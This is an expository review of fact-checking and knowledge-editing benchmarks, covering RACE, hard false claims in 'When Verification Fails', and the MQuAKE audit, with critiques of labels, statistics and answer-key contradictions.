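| HealthVer, health (924) | 57.7% | 55.0% | 51.8% | 55.4% | 55.8% |
| PubHealth, health (1,172) | 53.6% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
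| FM2, adversarial game (1,169) | 51.0% | 61.5% | 50.7% | 62.2% | 61.2% |
| VitaminC (54,012) | 58.3% | 67.1% | 68.1% | 66.5% | 67.7% |

With T5-base, RACE raised accuracy on seven of the nine collections. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it helps a verifier generalise to new subjects, but the evidence for that is thin. The gains on PolitiHop and SciFact amount to five claims each. On the four collections about politics, science and health, always giving the same verdict would have been more accurate than the trained verifier in every case except PubHealth with T5-large.

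The results also seem to vary by a few points for no clear reason. Skipping the editing stage lowered accuracy on HoVer from 83.2% to 80.8%, but skipping both the editing and the requirement to mention every passage lowered it only to 83.0%.

Later work provides better evidence for training on artificial multi-step claims. Seo and colleagues built true claims from facts in linked Wikipedia articles, and made false or unsupported ones by removing articles or changing details. Adding 25,200 of these examples to the training data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on their cleaned sample of HoVer from 75.6 to 81.0.

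### Turning the method into a test

A few wrong labels among thousands of training examples may do little harm, but in a test each one penalises a model that reasons correctly. RACE relies on a checker that was right 81% of the time on a mixture of supported, refuted and undecidable claims. The checker was also trained on HoVer's merged verdict, which Zhu and colleagues treated as "refuted", so it may have learned to count missing information as a contradiction. Using it as a filter also removes correctly labelled items that are hard for the checker, which a test should keep. A test would need labels that people set or that follow from how the items are made.

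Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, take the second approach. They have GPT-4o write a claim from a chain of facts in a document, then remove one of those facts from the document. In the racing example, removing the statement that Carpentier was the 1997 rookie would leave the claim unsupported, and no model would have to judge the result. This tests the hidden link directly, but the label is "not supported" rather than "refuted". The label is also correct only if nothing else in the document supplies the missing fact.

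Rewrites by newer language models still need human checks. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite evidence so that it implied something different about a claim. Three annotators examined 100 of the results and found that 88 matched the intended label. An error rate of 12% could easily hide a difference of a few percentage points between two models.

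A test also needs to distinguish claims that contradict the source from claims that add a detail the source doesn't mention. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) uses GPT-4o to alter a true claim in each of these ways. Annotators agreed with 97% to 99% of the labels in a sample of 540 claims, but the sample contained only claims written directly from a summary and none of those built from chains of facts.

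RACE's varied wording also makes test results harder to interpret. If a new claim differs from the original in length, vocabulary and several facts at once, we can't tell which change caused a wrong verdict. *CECOR*, by a different team (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes smaller changes by splitting a claim into steps, putting an error into one step and rejoining the steps. One of its claims says that José Echegaray worked in a wider range of professions than Graham Swift, and the false version changes "wider" to "narrower". A reader still has to look up both men. *CECOR* uses its false versions mainly to train models that correct errors. Its HoVer test set comes from the same procedure, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of error.

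Finally, RACE leaves out a useful pair. T5 writes the new claim *c′* from the edited evidence *E′*, so *E′* should support it. Including that pair would give a set of four for each original true claim:

| | Original evidence *E* | Edited evidence *E′* |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim *c* | Supported | Refuted |
| New claim *c′* | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim is true under one version of the evidence and false under the other, and each version supports one claim and refutes the other. A model that looked at only the claim or only the evidence would therefore get half of the verdicts right, and never all four in a set. The *Mannix* claim would fail in the fourth cell because it has 1877 where the edited evidence has 1977. A tester would therefore have to check every new claim against both versions of the evidence.

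The fourth pair also requires a model to treat as true a claim that conflicts with what it learned in training. Zhu and colleagues encountered this conflict when they considered using large language models to write the claims. Given the edited evidence, the models sometimes wrote something irrelevant or failed to produce a claim, so RACE uses smaller models trained for the task.

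## Claims that are false in one inconspicuous part

A reader can reject most of the false claims described so far by finding one wrong name, date or number. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses claims that are harder to reject, because the most noticeable part is true and the error is in a less noticeable part. Eight commercial models accepted these claims more often than ordinary false ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that models tend to check the most noticeable part of a claim and skip the rest, but other explanations fit the results about as well.

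### Two rules and a shortcut

Let a claim *c* have sub-claims c₁ to cₙ, which Liu and colleagues call constraints, and let E be the set of passages in the evidence. Under the closed-world assumption, an idea from database theory, a reader treats whatever the evidence does not support as false:

accept *c* if, for every cᵢ, some passages in E together imply cᵢ; otherwise reject *c*

Under the open-world assumption, a lack of support is no reason to reject anything:

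reject *c* if some passages in E together imply that *c* is false; otherwise accept *c*

The shortcut, "salient-constraint checking", applies the strict rule to a single sub-claim. Liu and colleagues define the salience of a sub-claim as how directly the evidence speaks to it, without any need to combine passages. If c* is the most salient sub-claim, the shortcut is:

accept *c* if a single passage in E implies c*; otherwise reject *c*

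The town example shows where the three procedures differ. Suppose the most salient sub-claim is the population in 2020, which a reader can look up in one census table.

| Claim about the town from 2010 to 2020 | Closed-world rule | Open-world rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grew from 40,000 to 50,000 people, faster than the country | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| It grew from 40,000 to 60,000 people, faster than the country | Reject | Reject | Reject |
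| It grew from 40,000 to 50,000 people, more slowly than the country | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| It grew from 40,000 to 50,000 people, faster than its neighbours | Reject | Accept | Accept |

The strict rule and the shortcut give the same verdicts on claims like the first two, so a test made up of such claims cannot show which one a model follows. They give different verdicts on the third claim. Its population figures are correct, and a reader can find the error only by using both censuses and the national report. Liu and colleagues call such claims compositionally infeasible. I will call them hard false claims.

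A model that does worse on hard false claims than on ordinary ones isn't necessarily using the shortcut by default, though they go on to argue that it must be. It might check every part of the third claim but get the comparison wrong. The evidence doesn't cover the neighbours, so the model might also accept the fourth claim because it follows the open-world rule.

### How much combining ordinary tests require

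The argument also assumes that ordinary false claims contain one conspicuous error. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), by two members of the same team, provides some support for this. They had GPT-4o-mini judge 30,400 claims from nine collections and write out its reasoning. They dropped the 21% of cases in which its verdict differed from the official label, read 1,000 of the others, and sorted the reasoning into six patterns.

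Finding a passage that matches the claim was by far the most common pattern. Combining several pieces of information was much rarer overall, although about half of the claims in one collection of news summaries needed it. Checking a sequence of steps was the rarest, at no more than about 0.9% in any collection.

These figures probably understate the reasoning that the collections require, because Rao and Callison-Burch left out the claims that GPT-4o-mini got wrong, which are likely to include many of the harder ones. Written reasoning also doesn't always show what checking a claim requires. In one example, a small model trained on these traces compares "Water boils at 100C" with a document that gives 212F. It writes that 100C equals 100F, then that 100C equals 212F, and reaches the right verdict.

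None of the nine collections is among the three that Liu and colleagues use, and two of those three already require a good deal of combining:

- NLI4CT contains 2,400 statements about reports of breast cancer trials. Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *NLI4CT*, asked experts to write statements that a reader could judge only by understanding several rows of a report.
- SciTab contains 1,225 claims about tables in computer science papers. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SCITAB*, found that checking one takes 4.76 steps on average. In a sample of 60 refuted claims, 41.7% contained a wrong calculation.
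- SciVer contains claims about charts, tables and text in computer science papers. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SciVer*, divided them into four kinds, and Liu and colleagues used only the simplest, in which one piece of information is enough.

The eight models rejected between 81% and 93% of the ordinary false claims from SciTab. If many of these claims require arithmetic, models that checked only one table cell would probably have missed more of them, because one cell is usually not enough to detect a wrong calculation.

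### Building a claim with one hidden flaw

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, builds a three-layer graph from a true claim and its evidence, then changes one part of the graph.

1. **Observations.** The model writes down five facts that appear literally in the source.
2. **Context.** It writes three statements, each of which combines at least two observations.
3. **Interpretation.** It draws three conclusions, each of which combines at least two context statements.
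4. **Corruption.** It changes one context statement or conclusion and leaves the observations as they are.
5. **Propagation.** It explains how the change leads to a false conclusion, then writes a claim that states this conclusion using the original facts.

The instructions forbid changed numbers, swapped labels, outside knowledge, and errors that a reader could detect from a single value or sentence. Finally, a person reads each claim and discards the unsuitable ones.

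One example concerns a trial for invasive breast cancer. According to the observations, the trial is open only to Japanese women who have this cancer, have had no earlier treatment, and have a tumour that is larger than 2 cm and produces too much of a protein called HER2. One context statement restricts eligibility to Japanese women with invasive breast cancer. GPT-5-mini changed this statement to say that women can take part regardless of nationality. The resulting claim is that women with HER2-positive invasive breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background".

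The claim is right about the disease and the size of the tumour, so a model that checked only those parts would accept it. But the example breaks the method's rule, because one sentence, "only Japanese women are eligible", is enough to refute the claim. The formal definition does allow an error that a single passage reveals, as long as the error is outside the most salient sub-claim. Such a claim tests whether a model checks every part, not whether it can combine facts.

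It is also debatable whether the false part is inconspicuous. The phrase about ethnic background is the new claim's main addition to the original and may well catch a reader's attention. Liu and colleagues did not measure which part of a claim people or models find most prominent.

### Results for eight models

For each collection, the models judged about 200 true claims, 200 ordinary false claims and 200 hard false ones. The table shows the percentage of false claims each model rejected, first for ordinary claims and then for hard ones, with the drop in brackets.

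| Model | NLI4CT | SciTab | SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 (5.4) | 93.0 → 91.0 (2.0) | 92.5 → 87.7 (4.8) |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 (6.4) | 92.0 → 82.5 (9.5) | 84.5 → 73.4 (11.2) |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 (14.2) | 88.0 → 77.0 (11.0) | 87.8 → 63.4 (24.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4 (11.7) | 81.0 → 67.0 (14.0) | 59.2 → 50.7 (8.4) |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 (12.7) | 89.0 → 74.0 (15.0) | 87.3 → 60.6 (26.7) |
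| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 (9.3) | 91.5 → 83.5 (8.0) | 90.6 → 76.1 (14.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 (5.4) | 92.5 → 89.5 (3.0) | 94.8 → 83.1 (11.7) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 (6.4) | 90.5 → 87.5 (3.0) | 91.1 → 85.9 (5.1) |

All 24 scores fall. The average drop is 8 or 9 points on NLI4CT and SciTab and 13 on SciVer. The drop on SciVer may be larger partly because its ordinary claims are designed to need only one piece of information, which makes the step up to the hard claims bigger.

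Liu and colleagues say that the drops exceed a sampling uncertainty of 3 points. But 3 points is roughly one standard error for a single score, and a drop is the difference between two scores. Its standard error is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For Gemini 3.0 Flash on NLI4CT, the standard error is 3.9 points, so the drop of 12.7 points is more than three standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 24 drops, 14 are clearly above the usual significance threshold of about two standard errors, two are borderline, and eight are below it.

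None of GPT-5.4's three drops reaches the threshold. Across the three collections combined, the drop is from 93% to 89%, or 2.5 standard errors, so the hard claims are probably somewhat more difficult for GPT-5.4. But the effect is small, and "consistent over-acceptance" describes Gemini 3.0 Flash and o4-mini much better.

Two checks help rule out simpler explanations. The hard claims tend to be longer, so Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each collection in a longer, more formal style, and the scores hardly changed. They also had Gemini 3.0 Flash reword 50 hard claims from each collection, in case GPT-5-mini favoured its own writing. This had no consistent effect, although GPT-5-mini's score on the SciVer claims rose from 66% to 78%. A change that large from rewording alone shows how uncertain a score on 50 claims is.

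Larger models did better on the hard claims, but they still rejected fewer of them than of the ordinary false claims. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study from the open Qwen3 family, rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims from NLI4CT and 73.4% of the hard ones. For small models, the gap depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The smallest Qwen3 model rejected 86.5% of ordinary false SciTab claims and 27% of hard ones at temperature 0, but there was no gap at temperature 1.

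Liu and colleagues also found that models accepted *true* claims more often when these combined several facts. Part of the drop may therefore occur because models accept such claims more readily, whether they are true or false. A tendency in the opposite direction, towards answering "false", distorted the scores in *NumPert*. Ruling this out would require comparing the hard false claims with true claims of the same kind, but the main results use ordinary true claims.

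### One person's labels

A model loses a point whenever it accepts a hard claim, so the results depend on those claims being false. One author checked them all and kept 203 of 242 for NLI4CT, 200 of 230 for SciTab and 180 of 213 for SciVer, or 84% to 87%. The source neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted most of the rejected claims. With so many borderline cases, a second reader would probably have kept a different set.

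The author also saw the graph and the corrupted statement before judging each claim. Knowing where the error is supposed to be makes it easier to agree that there is one. In *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of experts who judged claims about medical images without seeing the labels agreed with each other 65.4% of the time. Experts who saw the labels agreed with 84.9% of them. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about checks that are not blind.

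Liu and colleagues defend the single check by saying they wanted to diagnose a weakness, not publish a reusable test, but wrong labels affect a diagnosis too. If 5% of the hard claims were in fact acceptable, a model that judged everything correctly would show a drop of 5 points, about as large as GPT-5.4's. The study does not include a human score on the hard claims, which would help. Even on the original NLI4CT statements, three volunteers matched the official labels only 85% of the time.

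The SciVer scores also seem to include 33 claims that the author had rejected. Only 180 claims passed the check, but several of the published percentages are impossible with 180 claims. For instance, o4-mini's 63.4% would be 114.1 claims out of 180, but it matches 135 out of 213.

If the models accepted all 33, which is the worst case, leaving them out would reduce Gemini 3.0 Flash's drop on SciVer from 26.7 points to about 16 and eliminate Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some of the large drops would remain, but their size is uncertain. Without SciVer, GPT-5.4's pooled drop also falls just below the threshold for exceeding chance.

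### Contradicted or merely unsupported

By the formal definition, the evidence must contradict some part of a hard false claim. The published examples do not all meet this condition.

The SciTab example is about TVmax, a technique for directing a model's attention to parts of an image. In the table's three settings, the model attends to the whole image, to boxes drawn around objects, or to both. TVmax has the best overall score with the image alone and with both, but no row shows it with boxes alone. The corrupted conclusion is that TVmax achieves the highest accuracy "across all attention settings". The table neither establishes nor contradicts this, so the claim resembles the one about the town's neighbours.

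In the SciVer example, a chart compares two models at nine levels of noise. One is about 0.15 points ahead at level 3, and the false claim extends this advantage to most of the other levels. All five observations in the graph concern level 3 or the chart's labels. The graph therefore shows that level 3 alone can't justify the claim, but a reader would have to look at the rest of the chart to see that the claim is false.

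Many of the other changes probably have the same result, because overgeneralising from a true fact often produces a claim that is unsupported but not contradicted. Most ordinary false claims come from changing a number or reversing a relationship, which produces a contradiction. Ordinary and hard claims therefore differ in the kind of flaw as well as in how conspicuous it is, and comparing them does not separate the two effects. A model that tends towards the open-world rule would do worse on the hard claims even if it checked every part of them.

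The standard prompt could be read as allowing that rule. Its instruction to decide whether the evidence supports the claim suggests the closed-world rule, but the two possible verdicts were "feasible" and "infeasible". In ordinary English, a claim that the evidence does not settle is still feasible.

Other projects draw the line in different places:

- Lu and colleagues gave SciTab a third verdict, "not enough info".
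- Wang and colleagues gave SciVer two verdicts but told models to treat missing evidence or ambiguity as a reason to reject.
- *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) puts contradicted claims and claims without evidence under "refute", and keeps "uncertain" for claims on which the relevant evidence is inconclusive.
- Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, added medical definitions to true NLI4CT statements and kept the label "entailment", although the trial reports do not contain the definitions. Under the closed-world rule, these statements would be false.

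Unsupported additions are worth testing because they are common in practice. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined medical answers in which language models quoted their sources. The quotations supported most claims at least partly and rarely contradicted one, but they often did not support the whole claim.

### Missing facts or failing to combine them

A model might accept a hard false claim because it overlooks a relevant fact or because it fails to combine the facts it has. To find out which, Liu and colleagues gave the models parts of the uncorrupted graph along with the evidence.

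| Added to the evidence | Hard false claims rejected |
|---|---|
| Observations | No consistent change |
| Observations and context | Some improvement |
| The whole graph | Close to 100% on NLI4CT and SciTab, no better than without the graph on SciVer |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can find the facts but can't combine them on their own. The first row is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the observations come from the original true claim and may not include the facts that refute the false one. In the SciVer example, a list of facts about level 3 cannot help a model judge the other levels.

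The result in the last row is expected, because the whole graph includes the correct version of the statement that GPT-5-mini corrupted, so a model can find the error by comparing two sentences. Liu and colleagues also report this experiment only for false claims, so we can't tell from these results whether the graph makes models more likely to reject claims in general, including true ones.

A model that takes the shortcut does not look at the other sub-claims, while a model that cannot combine facts looks at them and makes a mistake. The same drop in accuracy cannot by itself be evidence for both explanations.

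The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. For NLI4CT, Liu and colleagues had a language model score three models' reasoning from 0 (only the shortcut) to 100 (a complete check). The reasoning averaged 64 to 71 when the models wrongly accepted a hard claim, which is closer to a complete check than to the shortcut, and 91 to 92 when they correctly rejected one. Overall, reasoning about hard claims scored higher than reasoning about ordinary false claims.

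These scores are rough. Their correlation with one person's scores was only 0.47, and two of the four criteria depend partly on the verdict, so wrong answers score lower almost by definition. Even so, the scores suggest that models often look at more than one part of a hard claim before accepting it.

### Stricter instructions and more training

If the models merely follow the wrong rule, telling them the right one should help. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3.0 Flash. One prompt stated the open-world rule and another stated the closed-world rule. Two more combined these rules with an instruction to split the claim into sub-claims and check each one.

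The stricter prompts made the model reject more hard false claims, but also more true ones. Even with the strictest prompt, it rejected hard false claims less often than ordinary false ones. When Liu and colleagues plotted the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted, the results for all five prompts, including the standard one, lay along a single smooth curve, as did the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the standard prompt. The researchers conclude that model families differ in how readily they reject claims, not in how well they reason.

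That may be true of these two models, but the main results do not support it in general. The last column of this NLI4CT table shows how much more often each model accepted a true claim than a hard false one.

| Model | True claims accepted | Hard false claims rejected | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 88.7% | 68.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 86.2% | 61.9 points |
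| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 73.9% | 60.0 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 73.4% | 44.7 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash are about equally good at telling true claims from false ones, although Claude's drop was less than half as large. GPT-4o-mini is clearly worse. It rejected about as many hard claims as Gemini, but its acceptance rate for true claims was 15 points lower, which a difference in strictness cannot explain. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude on both measures in all three collections, but the margins in any single collection were small enough to be due to chance.

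Splitting a claim into parts may have helped little because the model still had to find the evidence for each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved the verdicts when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference on the same collection when every sub-claim came with the evidence for the whole claim.

Strictness can also make models miss supported claims in ordinary fact-checking. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model instructed to require evidence for the whole claim answered "not enough information" for 59 of 105 claims that human annotators considered supported. One of these claims named two men who had been jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The annotators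 still took it to be the same case. Some models are this cautious even without strict instructions. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 33.7% of the supported claims.

The two Pennsylvania papers differ on whether this strictness is a fault. *When Verification Fails* treats requiring support for every component of a claim as the correct standard. Rao and Callison-Burch classify "requiring complete explicit evidence for all components of a claim" as a type of error, which they call overcautiousness. It accounted for 41.4% of their small model's errors on scientific claims. For example, the model rejected a claim that mentions the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document does not state the number of genomes.

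Training did not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on claims that combine several facts, first by having it imitate worked examples and then by rewarding correct verdicts. Both methods made it reject more claims of every kind without improving its reasoning. Liu and colleagues give no figures for this experiment, so it is hard to say how general the failure is. Aarnes and Setty had more success training a model of the same size to check claims with changed numbers, but most of those claims could be checked by comparing them directly with the evidence.

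### Comparing two versions

Asking a model which of two versions is better supported can avoid much of the dispute about strictness. SciClaimEval, a 2026 competition on scientific claims, provides material for such a test. According to *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026), rewriting a claim to make it false can leave clues in the wording, so the organisers changed the table or figure instead. As in the VitaminC test, most claims come with two versions of the evidence, and a system must judge both correctly to score.

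*SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the pairs by looking for identical claims. Its system labelled the version with the higher support score as supported and the other as refuted. On the development data, this raised the share of pairs judged correctly from 72.2% to 93.5%. Much of the original error therefore came from the system's threshold for accepting a claim, not from scoring the wrong version higher.

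Claude Fable 5, which is newer than any of the models Liu and colleagues tested, got 98.15% of the pairs right on the competition's hidden test set, apparently with the same pairing rule. The organisers' edits, however, are small changes to a table or figure, and finding one may not require combining several facts. Pairing each hard false claim with the true claim it came from would extend the comparison to hidden flaws. In the breast cancer example, a model would see the trial report with both claims and choose the one that does not alter the eligibility rules.

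## Counterfactual facts that contradict each other: MQuAKE and its audit

In the tests described so far, a model judges each changed item separately, so a change to one item can't affect another. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test in which changes can affect other items. A tester may give one system thousands of invented facts at once, then ask questions that each take two to four steps to answer. Each question has one correct answer when only its own changes apply, but when all the changes applied together, about a third of the dataset's original answers were wrong.

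### What knowledge editing is

Knowledge editing means changing a language model's answers about particular facts without retraining it from scratch. Its main use is keeping a model up to date, for example when Britain has a new prime minister. Some methods alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Others leave the weights unchanged and store the new facts in a separate memory, from which they are retrieved when the model answers.

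Earlier tests checked whether an edited model could repeat the new fact and whether its answers about unrelated facts stayed the same. MQuAKE also tests questions whose answers depend on the new fact. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too.

A fact here is a triple (s, r, o) of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit replaces the object o with a new object, o*, and keeps the subject and relation. A multi-step question follows a chain of facts in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next.

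### How MQuAKE changes a chain

Zhong, Wu and colleagues drew chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database, using 37 relations and only well-known people, places and things. They dropped every chain with a fact that GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, could not recall. Then they replaced one or more objects in each chain with random alternatives of a suitable kind and followed the chain from there.

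One of their questions is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?"

| Step | Real chain | Changed chain |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| That person's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow (real) |
| That employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

Unedited facts still hold, as in Pearl's account, so James Watt keeps his real employer even though he died almost two centuries before the film came out. The scenario is absurd, but the question has exactly one answer.

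That answer also depends on the middle row. "Beijing" is correct only as long as no other item gives James Watt a different employer.

The full collection has 9,218 items. Most researchers use a subset of 3,000, which originally had 1,000 items of each length. A separate collection, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 items based on real changes in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a system gets credit if it answers any one correctly.

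### The results of 2023

The first experiments applied the edits for one item at a time. These are the GPT-J results from a version of the paper that uses a repaired subset.

| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions, direct answer | Multi-step questions, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scored on the real answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
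| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

All four methods change the model's weights. MEMIT made the model repeat nearly every new fact, yet the model could rarely use those facts in a chain. Contradictions between items cannot explain this, because only one item's edits were applied at a time. Even before editing, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the chained questions, though it could recall every fact in them separately.

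*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the poor results of ROME, which writes a fact into a single layer of the model. Previous research suggests that a model works out the first step of a question in its earlier layers and the second step in later ones. If the new fact belongs to the second step but is stored in an early layer, the model has already passed that layer when it reaches the second step. With the edit at layer 5 of GPT-J, the model correctly answered 28.3% of two-step questions with a changed first step but only 3.9% of those with a changed second step. With the edit at layer 20, the figures were 3.3% and 10.0%.

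Writing the same fact into six layers raised the average from 16.1% to 31.6%. But it also lowered the score for preserving the model's knowledge of related facts from 76 to 17 out of 100.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues proposed a memory method, MeLLo, as an alternative. The model splits the question into steps and drafts an answer to the current one. A search tool finds the stored edit that most resembles this step, and if the edit contradicts the draft, the model changes its answer. When the memory held one item's edits, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of the questions with GPT-J and 52.1% with GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 figure fell to 30.9% when the memory held the edits for all 3,000 items.

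Part of that decline comes from the search. The tool found every edit needed for 88% of the questions when the memory was small and for 60% when it was full. A full memory also contains edits that were never meant to be true at the same time.

### An edit that alters an unedited question

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, audited the collection and found five kinds of error. (The two papers have different lead authors, both named Zhong.) Their first example involves two questions about the Indian actor Kamal Haasan, one asking for the capital of his country of citizenship and the other for that country's continent.

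Suppose a tester edits only the item about the capital, which makes Haasan a citizen of the United States. A system that applies this fact consistently will say that his country is in North America. The answer key for the other, unedited item still gives Asia, so the system's correct answer is marked wrong.

Such overlaps are common because the chains use few relations and well-known subjects. The construction rules also allow countries as objects only in the last two steps, so many chains pass through the same countries near the end. An edited item has two edits on average, so when the auditors picked 100 items to edit, they made roughly 200 edits, which affected 2,013 of the other 2,900 items.

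An edit can touch an item and still leave its old answer correct. If the edit had made Haasan a citizen of Japan, for example, his country would still be in Asia. The audit's experiments suggest that many touched items are like this, or that systems overlook many edits. Editing 1,000 items left only 228 of the 2,000 unedited items untouched. Yet one system matched the old answers on 43% of the unedited items, or about 870, so several hundred of these matches must have come from touched items.

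### Edits that alter each other's answers

Two edited items can also interfere with each other, because most items leave at least one fact in the chain unchanged. The auditors give the example of two questions that ask who created the official language of Helsinki. One identifies the city as the place where the politician Matti Vanhanen worked, and the other as the place where the company Housemarque has its headquarters.

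| | Vanhanen item | Housemarque item |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Helsinki's official language is Black Speech | William Shakespeare created Finnish |
| Language in the item's own chain | Black Speech | Finnish |
| Answer in the key | J. R. R. Tolkien | William Shakespeare |
| Answer with both edits in force | J. R. R. Tolkien | J. R. R. Tolkien |

Both answers in the key are correct if each question is tested with only its own edits. When the edits are combined, Helsinki has a new language, so the edit that makes Shakespeare the inventor of Finnish no longer affects the answer to the Housemarque question. A system is then marked correct on that question only if it fails to retrieve the Helsinki edit.

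These are the counts for the subset of 3,000. The percentages are shares of the edited or unedited items in each row.

| Items edited | Edited items affected by another item's edits | Unedited items affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 14 (14%) | 2,013 (69%) |
| 1,000 | 265 (27%) | 1,772 (89%) |
| 2,000 | 619 (31%) | 910 (91%) |
| 3,000 | 998 (33%) | – |

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, had already reported that 998 answers become wrong when all the edits apply at once. They removed the items with those answers and published the remaining 2,002 as a new test.

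Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) found the same problem through an odd result in *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing*. With GPT-3.5, their memory method scored 78% on the subset when they applied one item's edits at a time and 54% when they applied them all. On their own dataset, the score fell only from 86% to 81%. After they filtered out the conflicting items, the method's score fell much less as the number of edits grew. A good part of the steep decline therefore came from the answer key rather than from a failure to cope with a large memory.

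### Direct conflicts, missing steps and duplicates

Three items have directly conflicting edits about who makes the Ford Mustang. One changes the maker to Nintendo, and the other two change it to Fiat. No system can satisfy both versions at once, but no other items in the subset conflict this way.

Missing steps are far more common. One item's chain goes from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer, then to the employer's religion. But all three versions of the question are only about Mohler's own religion, for example "Which religion does Albert Mohler follow?" If an edit gives Mohler a new employer, the expected answer may change, even though nothing in the question refers to his employer.

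The auditors counted 672 items among the 3,000, and another 233 in MQuAKE-T, in which all three questions leave out some part of the chain. They detected these by listing synonyms for each relation and flagging questions that used none of the listed words. They acknowledge that the lists cannot be complete, so some of the 672 may express the relation in words that are not listed.

When a question leaves out a step that the expected answer depends on, the answer key can be wrong for the question as written. Unlike the contradictions, this flaw is within a single item, so it affects the score even when only one item's edits are applied.

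Finally, the full collection contains 47 exact duplicate items. The subset and MQuAKE-T contain only four each, too few to matter much.

### Which counts apply to the published scores

According to the audit's summary, up to 33% or 76% of the questions and answers are corrupted, depending on how the test is run.

The 33% figure is 998 of 3,000 items, and it applies to the original procedure when all the edits are in force. The 76% figure comes from MQuAKE-T, where editing 100 items affects 1,421 of the 1,868. The corresponding figure for the main subset is 67%, or 2,013 of 3,000. The 76% and 67% figures apply only if the tester also scores the unedited items, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues did not do. Most later papers followed their procedure, so with 100 items edited, their share of affected items is about 14% rather than 67%. The auditors say this in the body of their paper but not in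 its summary.

Scoring the unedited items matters because a system that applies edits where they don't belong can do well on edited questions while getting unedited ones wrong. One of the audit's examples is a question about the capital of the country where *Premam*, an Indian film, originated. Nobody had edited that fact, but MeLLo retrieved an edit placing the origin of Carnatic music in Poland, then generated a question about the capital of Poland. The original procedure would miss this error if the item was not among the edited ones.

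MQuAKE-T also shows that the contradictions in the main collection arise because its invented facts were drawn separately for each item, without ensuring that they agreed. The new facts in MQuAKE-T all describe the real world at one later time, so they nearly always agree. When all of its items are edited at once, only one is affected by another's edit.

### Repairing the collection

Some repairs were simple. The auditors changed Nintendo to Fiat, removed the duplicates, and had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, rewrite every question from its chain.

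The contradictions were harder to remove because so many items share facts. To handle them, the auditors wrote a program that temporarily hides conflicting edits. Before a system answers a question, the program checks the question's chain for steps that this item leaves alone but another item changes. It removes those changes from the memory until the system has answered. For instance, when the question is about Housemarque, the program hides the edit about Black Speech. It never hides more edits than the chain has steps, so the system still has to search through thousands of others.

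This keeps every item but gives each question a slightly different set of facts. The collection is still inconsistent, but the program ensures that no single question is exposed to the contradictions. The program doesn't work for methods that change a model's weights, because a tester cannot remove a fact from the weights for one question and restore it for the next.

For those methods, the auditors selected 6,334 items with mutually compatible edits from the full collection. This subset includes all 3,668 items in which every fact is edited, because they have no unchanged step for another edit to disturb. It includes only 2,666 of the 5,503 items with at least one unchanged fact, and none of the 441 four-step items with a single edit. The subset therefore tests less often whether a system can combine a new fact with several old ones, which is arguably the situation that matters most in practice.

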